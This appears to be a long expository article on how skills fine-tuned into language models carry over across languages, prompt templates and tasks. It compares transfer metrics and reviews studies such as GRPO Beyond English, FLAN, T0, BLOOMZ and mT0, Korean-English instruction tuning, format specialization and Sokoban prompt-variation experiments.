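# How far skills trained in one language, prompt format or task carry over to others

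## What it means for a skill to carry over, and how this is measured

Language models acquire many of their skills in a narrow setting. After general training on text, developers train a model further on a smaller set of material, which is called fine-tuning. This material is often in English, uses one fixed prompt wording and covers tasks whose answers a program can check. People then use the model in other languages, inside other software and for other work. When a skill carries over to these new settings, researchers call it transfer, or generalisation.

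If a model is trained on mathematics in English and its score on the same problems in Swahili rises, something has carried over, since the training data contained no Swahili. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine open models, using generated puzzles in arithmetic, algebra, logic and similar fields. Training in English raised the average score by 25.9 percentage points on English puzzles and by 17.3 points on Swahili ones. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points. The Swahili gain from English training was therefore two thirds of the English gain but only about half of the gain from Swahili training, so the measured amount of carry-over depends on which comparison is used.

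### Training methods, templates and harnesses

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions with example answers, and training makes each successive token (word-piece) of the example more probable, so the model learns to imitate the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, and a program extracts each final answer and compares it with the answer key. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard reward scheme, in which a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable.

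A common algorithm for this, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and, in the usual version, divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the question has no effect on the model, so the method only works if the model already succeeds at least occasionally.

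The language, the prompt wording, the tool interface and the kind of task together make up the training context. Users don't see all of this context, because chat software wraps each message in a prompt template, a fixed text with special marker tokens. The choice of template alone can change a score. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the untrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy over eleven languages was 19.7% with one template, 21.8% with none and 29.2% with another. A study that tested the untrained model with the worst template could overstate the gain from training by up to 9.5 points.

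Models that act through tools also work inside a harness, the software that determines which tools are available, how the model must call them, how much of the earlier exchange it receives and when a run stops. Any feature that was present throughout training, such as a template, a call format or a language, may become a cue for the trained behaviour, which may then not appear when the cue is missing.

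### The transfer matrix

Researchers who train in several contexts and test in all of them can present the results as a transfer matrix, with training contexts as rows and test contexts as columns. This is part of the matrix that Dobler and colleagues published. Each entry is the gain in points over the untrained model, averaged over all nine models, on new instances of the puzzle types used in training.

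| Trained in | English test | French test | Telugu test | Swahili test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

The diagonal holds the gains from direct training. Each row shows how far one training run reached, and each column shows which training helped one test language most. Rows and columns can rank transfer differently. Along the rows, English-to-Swahili transfer (17.3 of 25.9, or 0.67) looks slightly better than Swahili-to-English transfer (20.4 of 32.2, or 0.63). The order reverses down the columns, where English training delivers 0.54 of the gain from direct training in Swahili, and Swahili training delivers 0.79 of the gain from direct training in English. The reversal occurs because direct training produced a larger gain in Swahili than in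 English.

Many studies have only a single row, which cannot show this. A matrix of gains also omits each language's starting score, and one popular measure of transfer depends heavily on that score.

### Three ways to score transfer

Write $a$ for the starting score and $g$ for the gain in points, with the subscript "train" for the training context and "new" for the other one. Write $d_{new}$ for the gain that direct training in the new context would bring. The three scores are then:

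$$\text{ratio of gains in points} = \frac{g_{new}}{g_{train}}$$

$$\text{ratio of relative gains} = \frac{g_{new}/a_{new}}{g_{train}/a_{train}}$$

$$\text{share of the direct gain} = \frac{g_{new}}{d_{new}}$$

Measures of transfer can give very different values for the same result. In an invented example, training in one language raises a model's score from 50% to 60% in that language and from 5% to 10% in a second language. Training directly in the second language would have added 20 points there. The transfer ratio, which is the gain in points in the second language divided by the gain in the first, is 5/10 = 0.5. The same ratio for relative gains is 100%/20% = 5. The gain in the second language as a share of the gain from direct training is 5/20 = 0.25.

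The second score is large only because of arithmetic. It equals the ratio of gains in points multiplied by $a_{train}/a_{new}$, which here is 50/5, so the ratio of 0.5 is multiplied by ten. The lower the new language's starting score, the larger this factor, whatever the model has learned. If that starting score is zero, the second score is undefined. This happened in tests by Yang and colleagues, where the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved no MATH500 problems in Swahili or Telugu. They also trained a Llama model on English mathematics. Its Tibetan score rose from 0.8% to 15.0%, a relative gain of 1,775%, while its Chinese score rose from 28.4% to 33.8%, a relative gain of 19%. Tibetan's gain in points was less than three times that of Chinese (14.2 against 5.4), but its relative gain was more than ninety times as large.

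Two transferability indices from 2025 nevertheless use relative gains, dividing the gain in the new context by the gain in the training context. Yang and colleagues, who trained models on mathematics in one or more languages and tested them in others, calculate this ratio for each benchmark and then average the ratios, so one benchmark with a tiny gain in the training context can dominate the result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects. They average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks before dividing, so one benchmark with a low starting score can dominate.

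Huan and colleagues' table illustrates the second danger. They gave one SFT model an index of +741.5% for transfer from mathematics to other reasoning tasks. Its relative gains on the four benchmarks in that group were +14%, −21%, −7% and +548%. The last came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the model scored only 10.7% before SFT. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25%. An RL model from the same experiment improved on all four benchmarks but received an index of +79.6%, roughly a ninth of the SFT model's. Readers therefore need the underlying scores to interpret these indices.

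Yang and colleagues say much the same of their relative index, which they treat as an auxiliary measure and checked against alternatives. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on English alone, the index was 1.16, which taken literally means more than complete transfer. The ratio of gains in points was 0.73 (0.84 in a second table in the same appendix). A third version, which divides each gain by the gap between the starting score and 100%, gave 0.40. This version has the opposite bias, making transfer look better in contexts that start with high scores. It gives 0.26 in the invented example.

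The plain ratio of gains in points is unreliable, chiefly when the denominator is small. The English gain behind that 0.73 was 4.4 points, or 22 problems out of 500, with a single sampled answer to each, so a few lucky answers would shift the ratio noticeably. The ratio can also mislead when both changes are losses. In the runs by Dobler and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B lost 12.0 points on hard mathematics in the training language and 14.3 points in other languages. Dividing the second loss by the first gives 1.19, which looks like excellent transfer.

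Comparing transfer with direct training shows whether collecting data in the new context is worthwhile, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The comparison requires a separate training run for each context, and poorly tuned direct training makes transfer look better than it is. Some of Dobler and colleagues' charts instead give the final *score* after transfer as a percentage of the final score after direct training. In the invented example that is 10/25, or 40%, although the share of the direct gain is only 25%, because the 40% counts points the model had before any training as transfer. The safest report gives both starting scores, both gains in points and, where available, the direct gain.

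### New ability, easier access and answer format

A model's score can rise for different reasons, even when the gain is well measured. The model may now solve problems it could not solve before. It may have been able to solve them already, but rarely on the first attempt. Or it may give the same answers as before, but now write them where the scoring program can detect them. Some of these gains are more likely than others to carry over to a new context.

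Answer format is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can score the same outputs in two ways. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for models trained by RL on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions outside it. On a question about a runner's speed, the untrained model ended with a plain sentence naming option B, while the trained model put the letter B in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. Both answers were right, but a program that detects only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 questions, the gain from training was 30.6 points when scored by that program and 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that accepts stated answers in either form. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with answer extractors from public code. When other language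 models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

These shares do not describe RL in general. Lyu measured outputs generated for the study and did not re-score any published result, and the format share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe. The 82% also depends on the extractors, since the one that also searched the running text for letters showed far less format gain. Still, it makes sense that RL would improve format, because it rewards answers that a program can find and so teaches the model to make them easy to find. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that the first 15 steps of such training mainly taught answer format. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, improved scores considerably, though less than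 rewarding correct ones.

Improvement on a new task can also come mostly from learning the answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested on the harder MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 13 points under strict scoring, which requires the trained answer format, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring.

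Researchers need more than one attempt per problem to tell whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one easier to access. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but the untrained model matches the trained one at large k, the training mostly increased how often the model produces solutions it could already reach. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found this pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. RL raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%.

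A second comparison keeps the untrained model's weights fixed and changes only how its answer begins. Zhang and colleagues' trained model opened its answers with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to start with that word recovered 35% of the RL gain. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain must have come from access to skills the model already had. Most of the rest came from later token choices. When the trained model chose the token only at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed, and the untrained model chose all other tokens, the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain.

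New ability is the hardest to establish because it is what remains after accounting for format and access. No finite number of attempts can prove that a model could never have found a solution. Many attempts can also overstate a model's ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and some of 256 attempts may reach the right one by bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did alone, so the trained model's own pass@256 understates how useful its choices are.

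How much a model gains also depends on its earlier training. Dobler and colleagues applied one recipe to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and to Qwen3-1.7B, the version its developer had already fine-tuned. On easy mathematics in the training language, the base model gained 52.5 points and the fine-tuned model 4.2, but the fine-tuned model still finished higher, at 71.4% against 58.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have produced much of the base model's gain. In the Swahili case, before attributing a rise from a very low start to transferred mathematical skill, researchers should therefore re-score the old Swahili answers leniently and give the untrained model many attempts in Swahili.

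### Skills and value traits

A skill is how well a model does a task, while a value trait is a disposition about what to do or refuse. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes skill, but whether a model writes one on request depends on its value traits. A test of skill usually has an answer key, and a higher score is better in every setting. A test of refusal needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. The trait has carried over only if the model still treats the two kinds of request differently.

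Some behaviour falls between habit and ability, such as a model's choice of reasoning language. This is the language in which it writes its intermediate steps. Dobler and colleagues rewarded some models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Models trained in a single language reasoned in it for 94.9% of their answers in that language. In languages absent from training, they reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the prompt's language 35% of the time. This looks like a habit that carried over only in part. It also rests on ability, because the reward could work only where the untrained model already used the language occasionally. The choice of language affects accuracy too, as models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average.

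The language of the reply is a similar case. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on English mathematics replied in the wrong language 76% of the time when the prompt did not specify a language, and 0.5% of the time when it did. The model could reply in the right language but usually did not unless told to. Its accuracy was higher without the instruction (57.8% against 54.2%), so a test that checks only the final answer would give it a better score when it usually replied in the wrong language.

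Refusal, the standard example of a value trait, also depends on skill. A model that complies with a harmful request in Swahili may lack the disposition to refuse in that language, or may have misread the request. Asking the model in Swahili what the request is for and whether it would cause harm helps distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a model that asks permission before deleting files in one harness but not in another may lack the disposition to ask in the second, or may not recognize the delete command there because its name is unfamiliar. Admitting ignorance is even harder to classify as a value or a skill, since it requires both a willingness to say "I don't know" and some accuracy about what the model knows.

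## Instruction tuning on many tasks, tested on unseen tasks and languages

A chat model has to follow instructions for tasks its developers never thought of. Developers usually teach this by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions in the hope that it will handle new ones. Researchers check whether it does by leaving some tasks out of training and testing the model on them.

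To test a model on unseen tasks, researchers sort datasets into families by type of task, tune the model on some families and test it on the others. Leaving out single datasets isn't enough, because labelling restaurant reviews as positive or negative isn't a new task for a model tuned to label film reviews that way.

### Unseen tasks: FLAN and T0

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied this design to a Google model with 137 billion parameters and called the tuned version FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve families and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. A dataset counted as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing from any family it belonged to, so each test family needed its own model, tuned on the remaining families. For example, the model tested on natural language inference (NLI) was tuned on translation,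 sentiment analysis and other tasks, but not on NLI. In NLI, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither.

Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* reports that instruction tuning improved results on 21 of 25 tasks. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN, the tuned model, also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of the 25. Tuning helped least on tasks that only required finishing a sentence, where an instruction added little. Many of the seven tasks that tested common sense or the meaning of pronouns took this form, and FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of the seven.

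Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, published a similar experiment a month later with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. They held out four task families at once: NLI, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word applies). T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. It also beat its own untuned version on all 11, which is better evidence of transfer than the comparison with GPT-3.

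The two studies had different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and suggested that the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters, and suggested that the difference came from their more varied prompts and from T0's pretraining, in which the model filled in masked words. Later, even the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a family of models pretrained only to predict the next token, gained from tuning on many tasks. That result is evidence against the capacity explanation and makes the pretraining explanation less likely.

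Instruction tuning probably helped these models partly by making skills they already had easier to use. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) tracked the error on individual unseen tasks during instruction tuning and found that most of the improvement came early. Instructions can also keep a model from using a skill it has. T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions without changing the model.

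### Unseen languages: BLOOMZ and mT0

Both of these studies trained mainly on English. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, extended the T0 recipe to two multilingual model families, BLOOM and mT5, and named the tuned versions BLOOMZ and mT0. BLOOM's developers had collected pretraining text in 46 natural languages, and mT5's in 101. The team compared three training mixtures:

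- P3, the T0 collection, has English tasks with English prompts.
- xP3 has tasks in 46 languages, still with English prompts.
- xP3mt has the same tasks, with many of the prompts machine-translated into the language of the task.

Tuning BLOOM on English tasks alone improved its performance in other languages. On held-out sentence completion, it raised the model's multilingual average by over 50%. This appears to be a relative gain, which would be about 25 percentage points because BLOOM started near the chance level of 50%. Tuning on the multilingual mixture, xP3, produced better results, even on English tasks. But xP3 also contains more tasks and prompts than the English mixture, P3, so the extra languages may not be the reason.

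The study also tested languages that were absent from the tuning data, such as Japanese and Russian. mT5 had been pretrained on these languages, but BLOOM's developers had not deliberately included them in its pretraining data. Comparing the two families shows how the effect of missing a language only in tuning differs from the effect of missing it in both pretraining and tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with English prompts for the largest model in each family.

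| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, tuned languages | BLOOMZ, other languages | mT0, tuned languages | mT0, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 33 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| XCOPA (cause or effect) | 50 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | 50 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

BLOOMZ scored above chance in languages that were not deliberately included in its training data, but on XCOPA only by about four points. mT0's scores dropped much less, and on two tests they did not drop at all. Whether a language appears in pretraining therefore seems to matter far more than whether it appears in tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size and architecture and the two groups of languages may differ in difficulty, but mT0's drop is smaller on all four tests.

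BLOOM had also seen a little of the "other" languages by accident. Muennighoff and colleagues searched 1% of the documents in its pretraining data and found that 0.54% of the sentences were Japanese and 0.006% were Thai. Even the Thai share would come to about 20 million tokens in the full collection. To check whether a model could solve XNLI without understanding the language, they compared how similarly the two texts were spelled. They found differences too small to explain the scores.

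The language of the instruction mattered too, but mainly on XNLI. BLOOMZ scored 53.0% there with English instructions and 40.4% with instructions that people had translated into the test language. Training on machine-translated prompts raised the score with translated instructions to 43.9% but lowered the score with English ones to 49.0%. The gain didn't appear to carry over to languages outside the tuning data, where the score with translated instructions was 35.7% with this training and 36.5% without it.

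Tuning also made BLOOMZ's answers too short for some tasks, because most answers in xP3 are short. Its solutions to programming problems averaged 144 characters, against 247 for BLOOM, and its pass@1 fell from 15.5% to 12.1%. A smaller BLOOMZ model scored 0 on a translation test whose reference texts averaged 1,965 characters, because its own answers averaged 122. When the researchers blocked it from stopping before 768 tokens, it scored 9.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, so it had kept some ability to translate at length.

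### Following instructions, replying in the right language and getting facts right

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned LLaMA-2, which was pretrained mostly on English, on English instructions and tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. They also tuned Tower-7B, a version of LLaMA-2-7B with further training on text in ten languages. Fluent speakers rated the models' free-text answers to 30 instructions from 0 to 2 on each criterion, because multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model replies in the user's language or makes things up. "Other" in the table is the average over French, Portuguese and Russian.

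| Base model | Tuning data | Helpful, English | Helpful, other | Right language, other | Factual, English | Factual, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 15,000 English examples | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1,000 English examples | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | the 15,000 plus translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.90 | 1.42 |
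| Tower-7B | 15,000 English examples | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.31 |

The first model nearly always replied in the user's language, although its tuning data contained only English. Its answers in other languages were less helpful than those in English, and a major reason was that more of them were factually wrong. Adding French, Portuguese and Russian translations to the tuning data made it reply in the right language almost every time, but its factual score outside English fell. Tower-7B, which had more multilingual pretraining than LLaMA-2-7B, also replied in the right language more often but was no more accurate. With only 30 instructions, the smaller differences may be noise.

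In English, the model tuned on 1,000 examples was as factually accurate as the first model and only slightly less helpful. In other languages it did much worse and often replied in the wrong language. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of these problems. The small dataset also came from different sources than the large one, so its size may not be the only cause.

Training settings mattered in the same way. Chirkova and Nikoulina tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. The lowest left the model undertrained, and its answers were less relevant in some languages. The highest tied it too closely to the training language, so it mixed languages within an answer. The middle one worked for all the fully fine-tuned models except those trained on the small dataset. Finding the right rate requires testing in other languages, but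 a rough automatic check of language, spelling and relevance was enough.

More complicated instructions often carried over too. The researchers added extra demands, such as a set number of options or a scientific style, and the model met 62% of them in English and 65% in Russian. The rates for some demands differed widely between the two languages. The model formatted its answer as a web page 57% of the time when asked in English and 14% when asked in Russian. But it answered in a third language, as requested, 79% of the time when asked in Russian and 47% when asked in English.

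The factual errors probably have little to do with tuning, which teaches a model few facts. Chirkova and Nikoulina didn't rate the untuned models, so their scores can't show whether the gap existed before tuning, but one of their examples suggests that it did. The model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often invented them in other languages. This would happen if it had learned the rules from English text and couldn't recall them in other languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found this kind of failure under controlled conditions, in models pretrained on the same facts in two artificial languages. One model answered perfectly when asked in a language in which it had read the fact. When asked in the other language about facts it had read in only one, it could still give years, but not cities.

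### Korean and English, trained in both directions

None of the studies so far compared English tuning with equally thorough tuning in another language, because large collections of non-English tasks hardly existed. For *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024), Han, Lee and colleagues assembled 51 Korean datasets with instructions written by specialists. They tuned one mT5 model on these and another on the English P3, held out seven task families in total, and tested both models in both languages.

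They suspected that unfamiliar instructions would hold the models back, since the two collections differ in style as well as language. So they also wrote what they called cross-lingual templates, which put the instruction for a test into the language and style of the training data and leave the content of the test unchanged. A model tuned in Korean would then read an English film review with a Korean instruction above it. These are the average scores on the held-out tasks:

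| Model | Korean tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned mT5 | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| Tuned in the other language | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| The same model, tested with cross-lingual templates | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Tuned in the language of the test | 51.3 | 56.9 |

With ordinary templates, English tuning produced 76% of the gain that Korean tuning did on Korean tests, and Korean tuning produced 46% of the gain that English tuning did on English tests. Cross-lingual templates raised these shares to 102% and 83%. Han and colleagues report average improvements of 20.7% and 13.6% over the baseline. These are points rather than relative gains, since 13.6 is the difference between 54.1 and 40.5. The 20.7 seems to refer to the Korean tests, where the gain in the detailed results is 21.9.

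The second and third rows describe the same model weights, so the templates must have helped the model use what it had already learned rather than added any ability. For the model tuned in Korean, a plain Korean translation of the English instructions raised the average from 48.1 to 51.4, and rewriting them in the style of the Korean training data raised it to 54.1, so language and style contributed about equally.

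Han and colleagues conclude that training on relevant tasks matters more than training in the right language. On Korean sentence completion, the model tuned in English scored slightly higher than the one tuned in Korean (53.3 against 53.1), and it reached 57.4 with cross-lingual templates. They suggest that it benefited from a similar multiple-choice dataset in P3. They also trained models on both collections and then added the held-out task families, but only in the language not used in the test. Adding English NLI raised the Korean NLI score from 44.5 to 58.4, and to 76.7 when some of the added English tasks had Korean-style instructions.

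This is good evidence that practising a task in one language helps in another, but weaker evidence that language matters less than task, because the two collections differ in both language and tasks. P3 contains more comprehension tasks, and most of the tests were comprehension tests. The model tuned in Korean scored only 55.3 on English sentence completion, even with the adapted templates, compared with 71.6 for the model tuned in English. The gains over the untuned model are also somewhat inflated, because mT5 was pretrained to fill in gaps, not to answer questions. It scored 1.2 on a Korean coreference task that required a written answer, and part of the rise to 23.5 after tuning must have come from learning to answer at all.

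### Results on newer models

Studies from 2024 suggested that models need very little multilingual data to follow instructions across languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites one in which two or three tuning languages sufficed and another in which 40 non-English examples did. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) revises the 2024 findings for Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models trained on varying numbers of languages. Performance in languages with plenty of available text soon stopped improving as more languages were added, and it was about as good when those languages were left out of the training mixture as when they were included. Languages with little text gained more from each addition and often needed examples of their own, especially in the smallest model.

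In current models, English-only tuning still carries over to other languages, though unevenly. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) trained Qwen3 on English examples to extract structured information from documents. The model's score in other languages rose by 4.53 points on average, but its Korean score hardly rose. The training covered only one task, so it was less varied than the training of Han and colleagues' model.

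*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a model on English tasks about harmful content and tested it in other languages, with the instructions still in English. Training on all the data lowered its scores on classification and functional tests below those of the untuned model, while training on 1,000 examples per dataset could improve results in other languages. The study attributes the poor results to the model adapting too closely to English, as Chirkova and Nikoulina do, although the two studies' findings on the amount of data seem to conflict. Chirkova and Nikoulina saw the problem with a small general dataset and the 2026 study with a large specialised one, so the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how well skills will carry over. Part of the improvement in the 2026 study arose because the untuned model, when asked to rewrite toxic text, often translated it into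 English without being asked, which lowered its score.

The tuning method also matters. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's study, models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave less helpful answers outside English than fully fine-tuned models (scoring 1.14 against 1.35). Snegha A, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on English with prefix methods, most of which add trainable vectors before the input or inside the model's layers. These methods beat LoRA by up to 6% on Belebele, a multilingual reading test. Model size alone may not close the gap between English and other languages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), Qwen3 models were tuned only on English. Their average Belebele score in other languages rose from 37.6%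 at 0.6 billion parameters to 47.8% at 4 billion, but was still 47.9% at 14 billion.

Writing the instruction in the test language doesn't always help either. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) found no clear benefit from machine-translated prompts in a model tuned on eleven languages. Its models classify statements instead of writing answers, so they may depend less on the wording of an instruction than BLOOMZ or mT5 does.

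### What counts as unseen

The held-out design depends on how researchers group datasets into families, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy". They grouped datasets more by the form of the task than by the skill it requires, so a held-out family can share skills with the training data. To limit this overlap, Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase detection from training when they tested NLI, because recognising that two sentences mean the same thing is similar to recognising that one follows from the other. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to NLI. But their training data still included multiple-choice questions, and Han and colleagues credit one such dataset with their model's success at sentence completion. A gain on an unseen family may therefore come from a similar task in the training data rather than from a general ability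 to follow instructions.

Pretraining is harder to control. Sanh and colleagues point out that websites with lists of trivia questions and answers are in effect training data for question answering, so a model may have been trained on a held-out task before tuning. It may also have been trained on held-out languages. About 10% of the pretraining data for FLAN's base model was not in English, and even LLaMA-2's included some text in other languages. Comparing a model with its untuned version still shows what tuning added, but it can't show that the model learned a task or language from scratch. Showing that requires controlling the pretraining data too, which is why *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* used artificial languages.

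## Changing the prompt wording or the tool interface after training

A fine-tuned model can fail on the same task in the same language if the instruction is reworded or the tools are renamed. A model can also have the opposite problem and keep using its training format in tasks that need a different one. BLOOMZ was a mild example, since tuning on short answers made its translations and programs too short.

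### Format specialization

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) described a more extreme case in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on RTE, an NLI dataset with only two answers, "True" and "False". During training they also tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with one solved example in each prompt. As accuracy on RTE rose, the trivia score fell sharply. After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of the trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of these two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

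The team called this format specialization. By "format" they meant whatever the training answers have in common, such as their language, length, punctuation or permitted words. Every RTE example pushes the model towards "True" or "False", while the relation between the two texts differs from one example to the next. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly and consistently towards the format than towards the task.

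To check that the model learned the format first, Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels. The shuffled answers kept the right form but no longer depended on the questions, so they could teach only the format. The team then compared the gradients from the original and shuffled datasets, meaning the directions in which each would change the model's weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the first step the similarity was close to 1, so the model was learning almost nothing but format. By step 400 it had dropped to about 0.2, and nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False".

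Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. First, the developer freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt has few parameters, so it can learn the format but usually not the whole task. Then the developer freezes the soft prompt, leaves it in place and trains the model. The answers are already in the right format because of the soft prompt, so most of the remaining errors concern the task, and the model's weights change mainly to correct them. After training, the developer keeps the soft prompt for tasks in the training format and removes it for everything else.

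ProMoT did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task and lost much less performance on other tasks, some of which improved. Training on RTE, a natural language inference (NLI) task, helped with summarization, and training on English–French translation helped with other language pairs. In one example, the models had to summarize a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The pretrained model wrote that he had won the British Grand Prix, the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "True", and the ProMoT model named the right race. Wang and colleagues suggest that NLI training may have taught the ProMoT model to keep closer to the source text. If so, ordinary fine-tuning may have taught the same skill, but answering in the RTE format would have hidden it.

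To use the method, someone has to decide whether each new task shares the training format, and the soft prompt may absorb more than the format. The main experiments also used a model without earlier instruction tuning. A modern chat model has already learned many answer formats, so its outputs are probably less likely to collapse into two words.

### Frozen prompts

Chat models can still learn to ignore an instruction if it never changes during training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, responding to earlier work that concluded that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes. They suspected that the training prompts, rather than SFT itself, caused the memorization.

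One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The team trained models on 3,981 correct moves from puzzles with one box on a 6×6 grid. The training prompts always called the moves "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". The team then tested the models with prompts that replaced these names with numbers, letters or a mixture of symbols and explained what each one meant, but the puzzles were no harder. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and Llama-3.1-8B solved 92%, but neither solved any with any of the new names.

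To test whether the models could still plan, the team built a "fake environment". Its prompt asked for numbers, but the program accepted only the original words. The Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles and the Llama model 90%. They still found the right moves, but they answered "Up" or "Left" even though the prompt asked for numbers. Early in training, the models had mostly used the names the prompt asked for, but they stopped doing so as training went on.

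Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed wording of the training prompt. The names of the moves were the same in every training example, so the model could reduce its errors without using them, and it attended only to the board, the part of the prompt that changed. The fixed wording had become a cue for the trained behaviour, and such cues might affect value traits as well as skills. Developers also create such cues on purpose, for example the template tokens that switch a model between think and no-think mode.

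To fix this, the team varied the prompt. For each training example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and explained them in the prompt. They also tried examples with worked reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that the Qwen model solved. The "harder puzzles" have two boxes on a 10×10 grid.

| Training | Training names | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Harder puzzles | Fake environment |
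|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Varied names, answers only | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Fixed names, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Varied names, worked reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

Training with varied names almost completely solved the problem of new instructions, but it didn't help with harder puzzles, where the score fell from 19% to 9%. Training with worked reasoning helped with the harder puzzles and partly with the new names. Training with both gave the best results in every column except the fake environment, where a model that follows its instructions should score zero.

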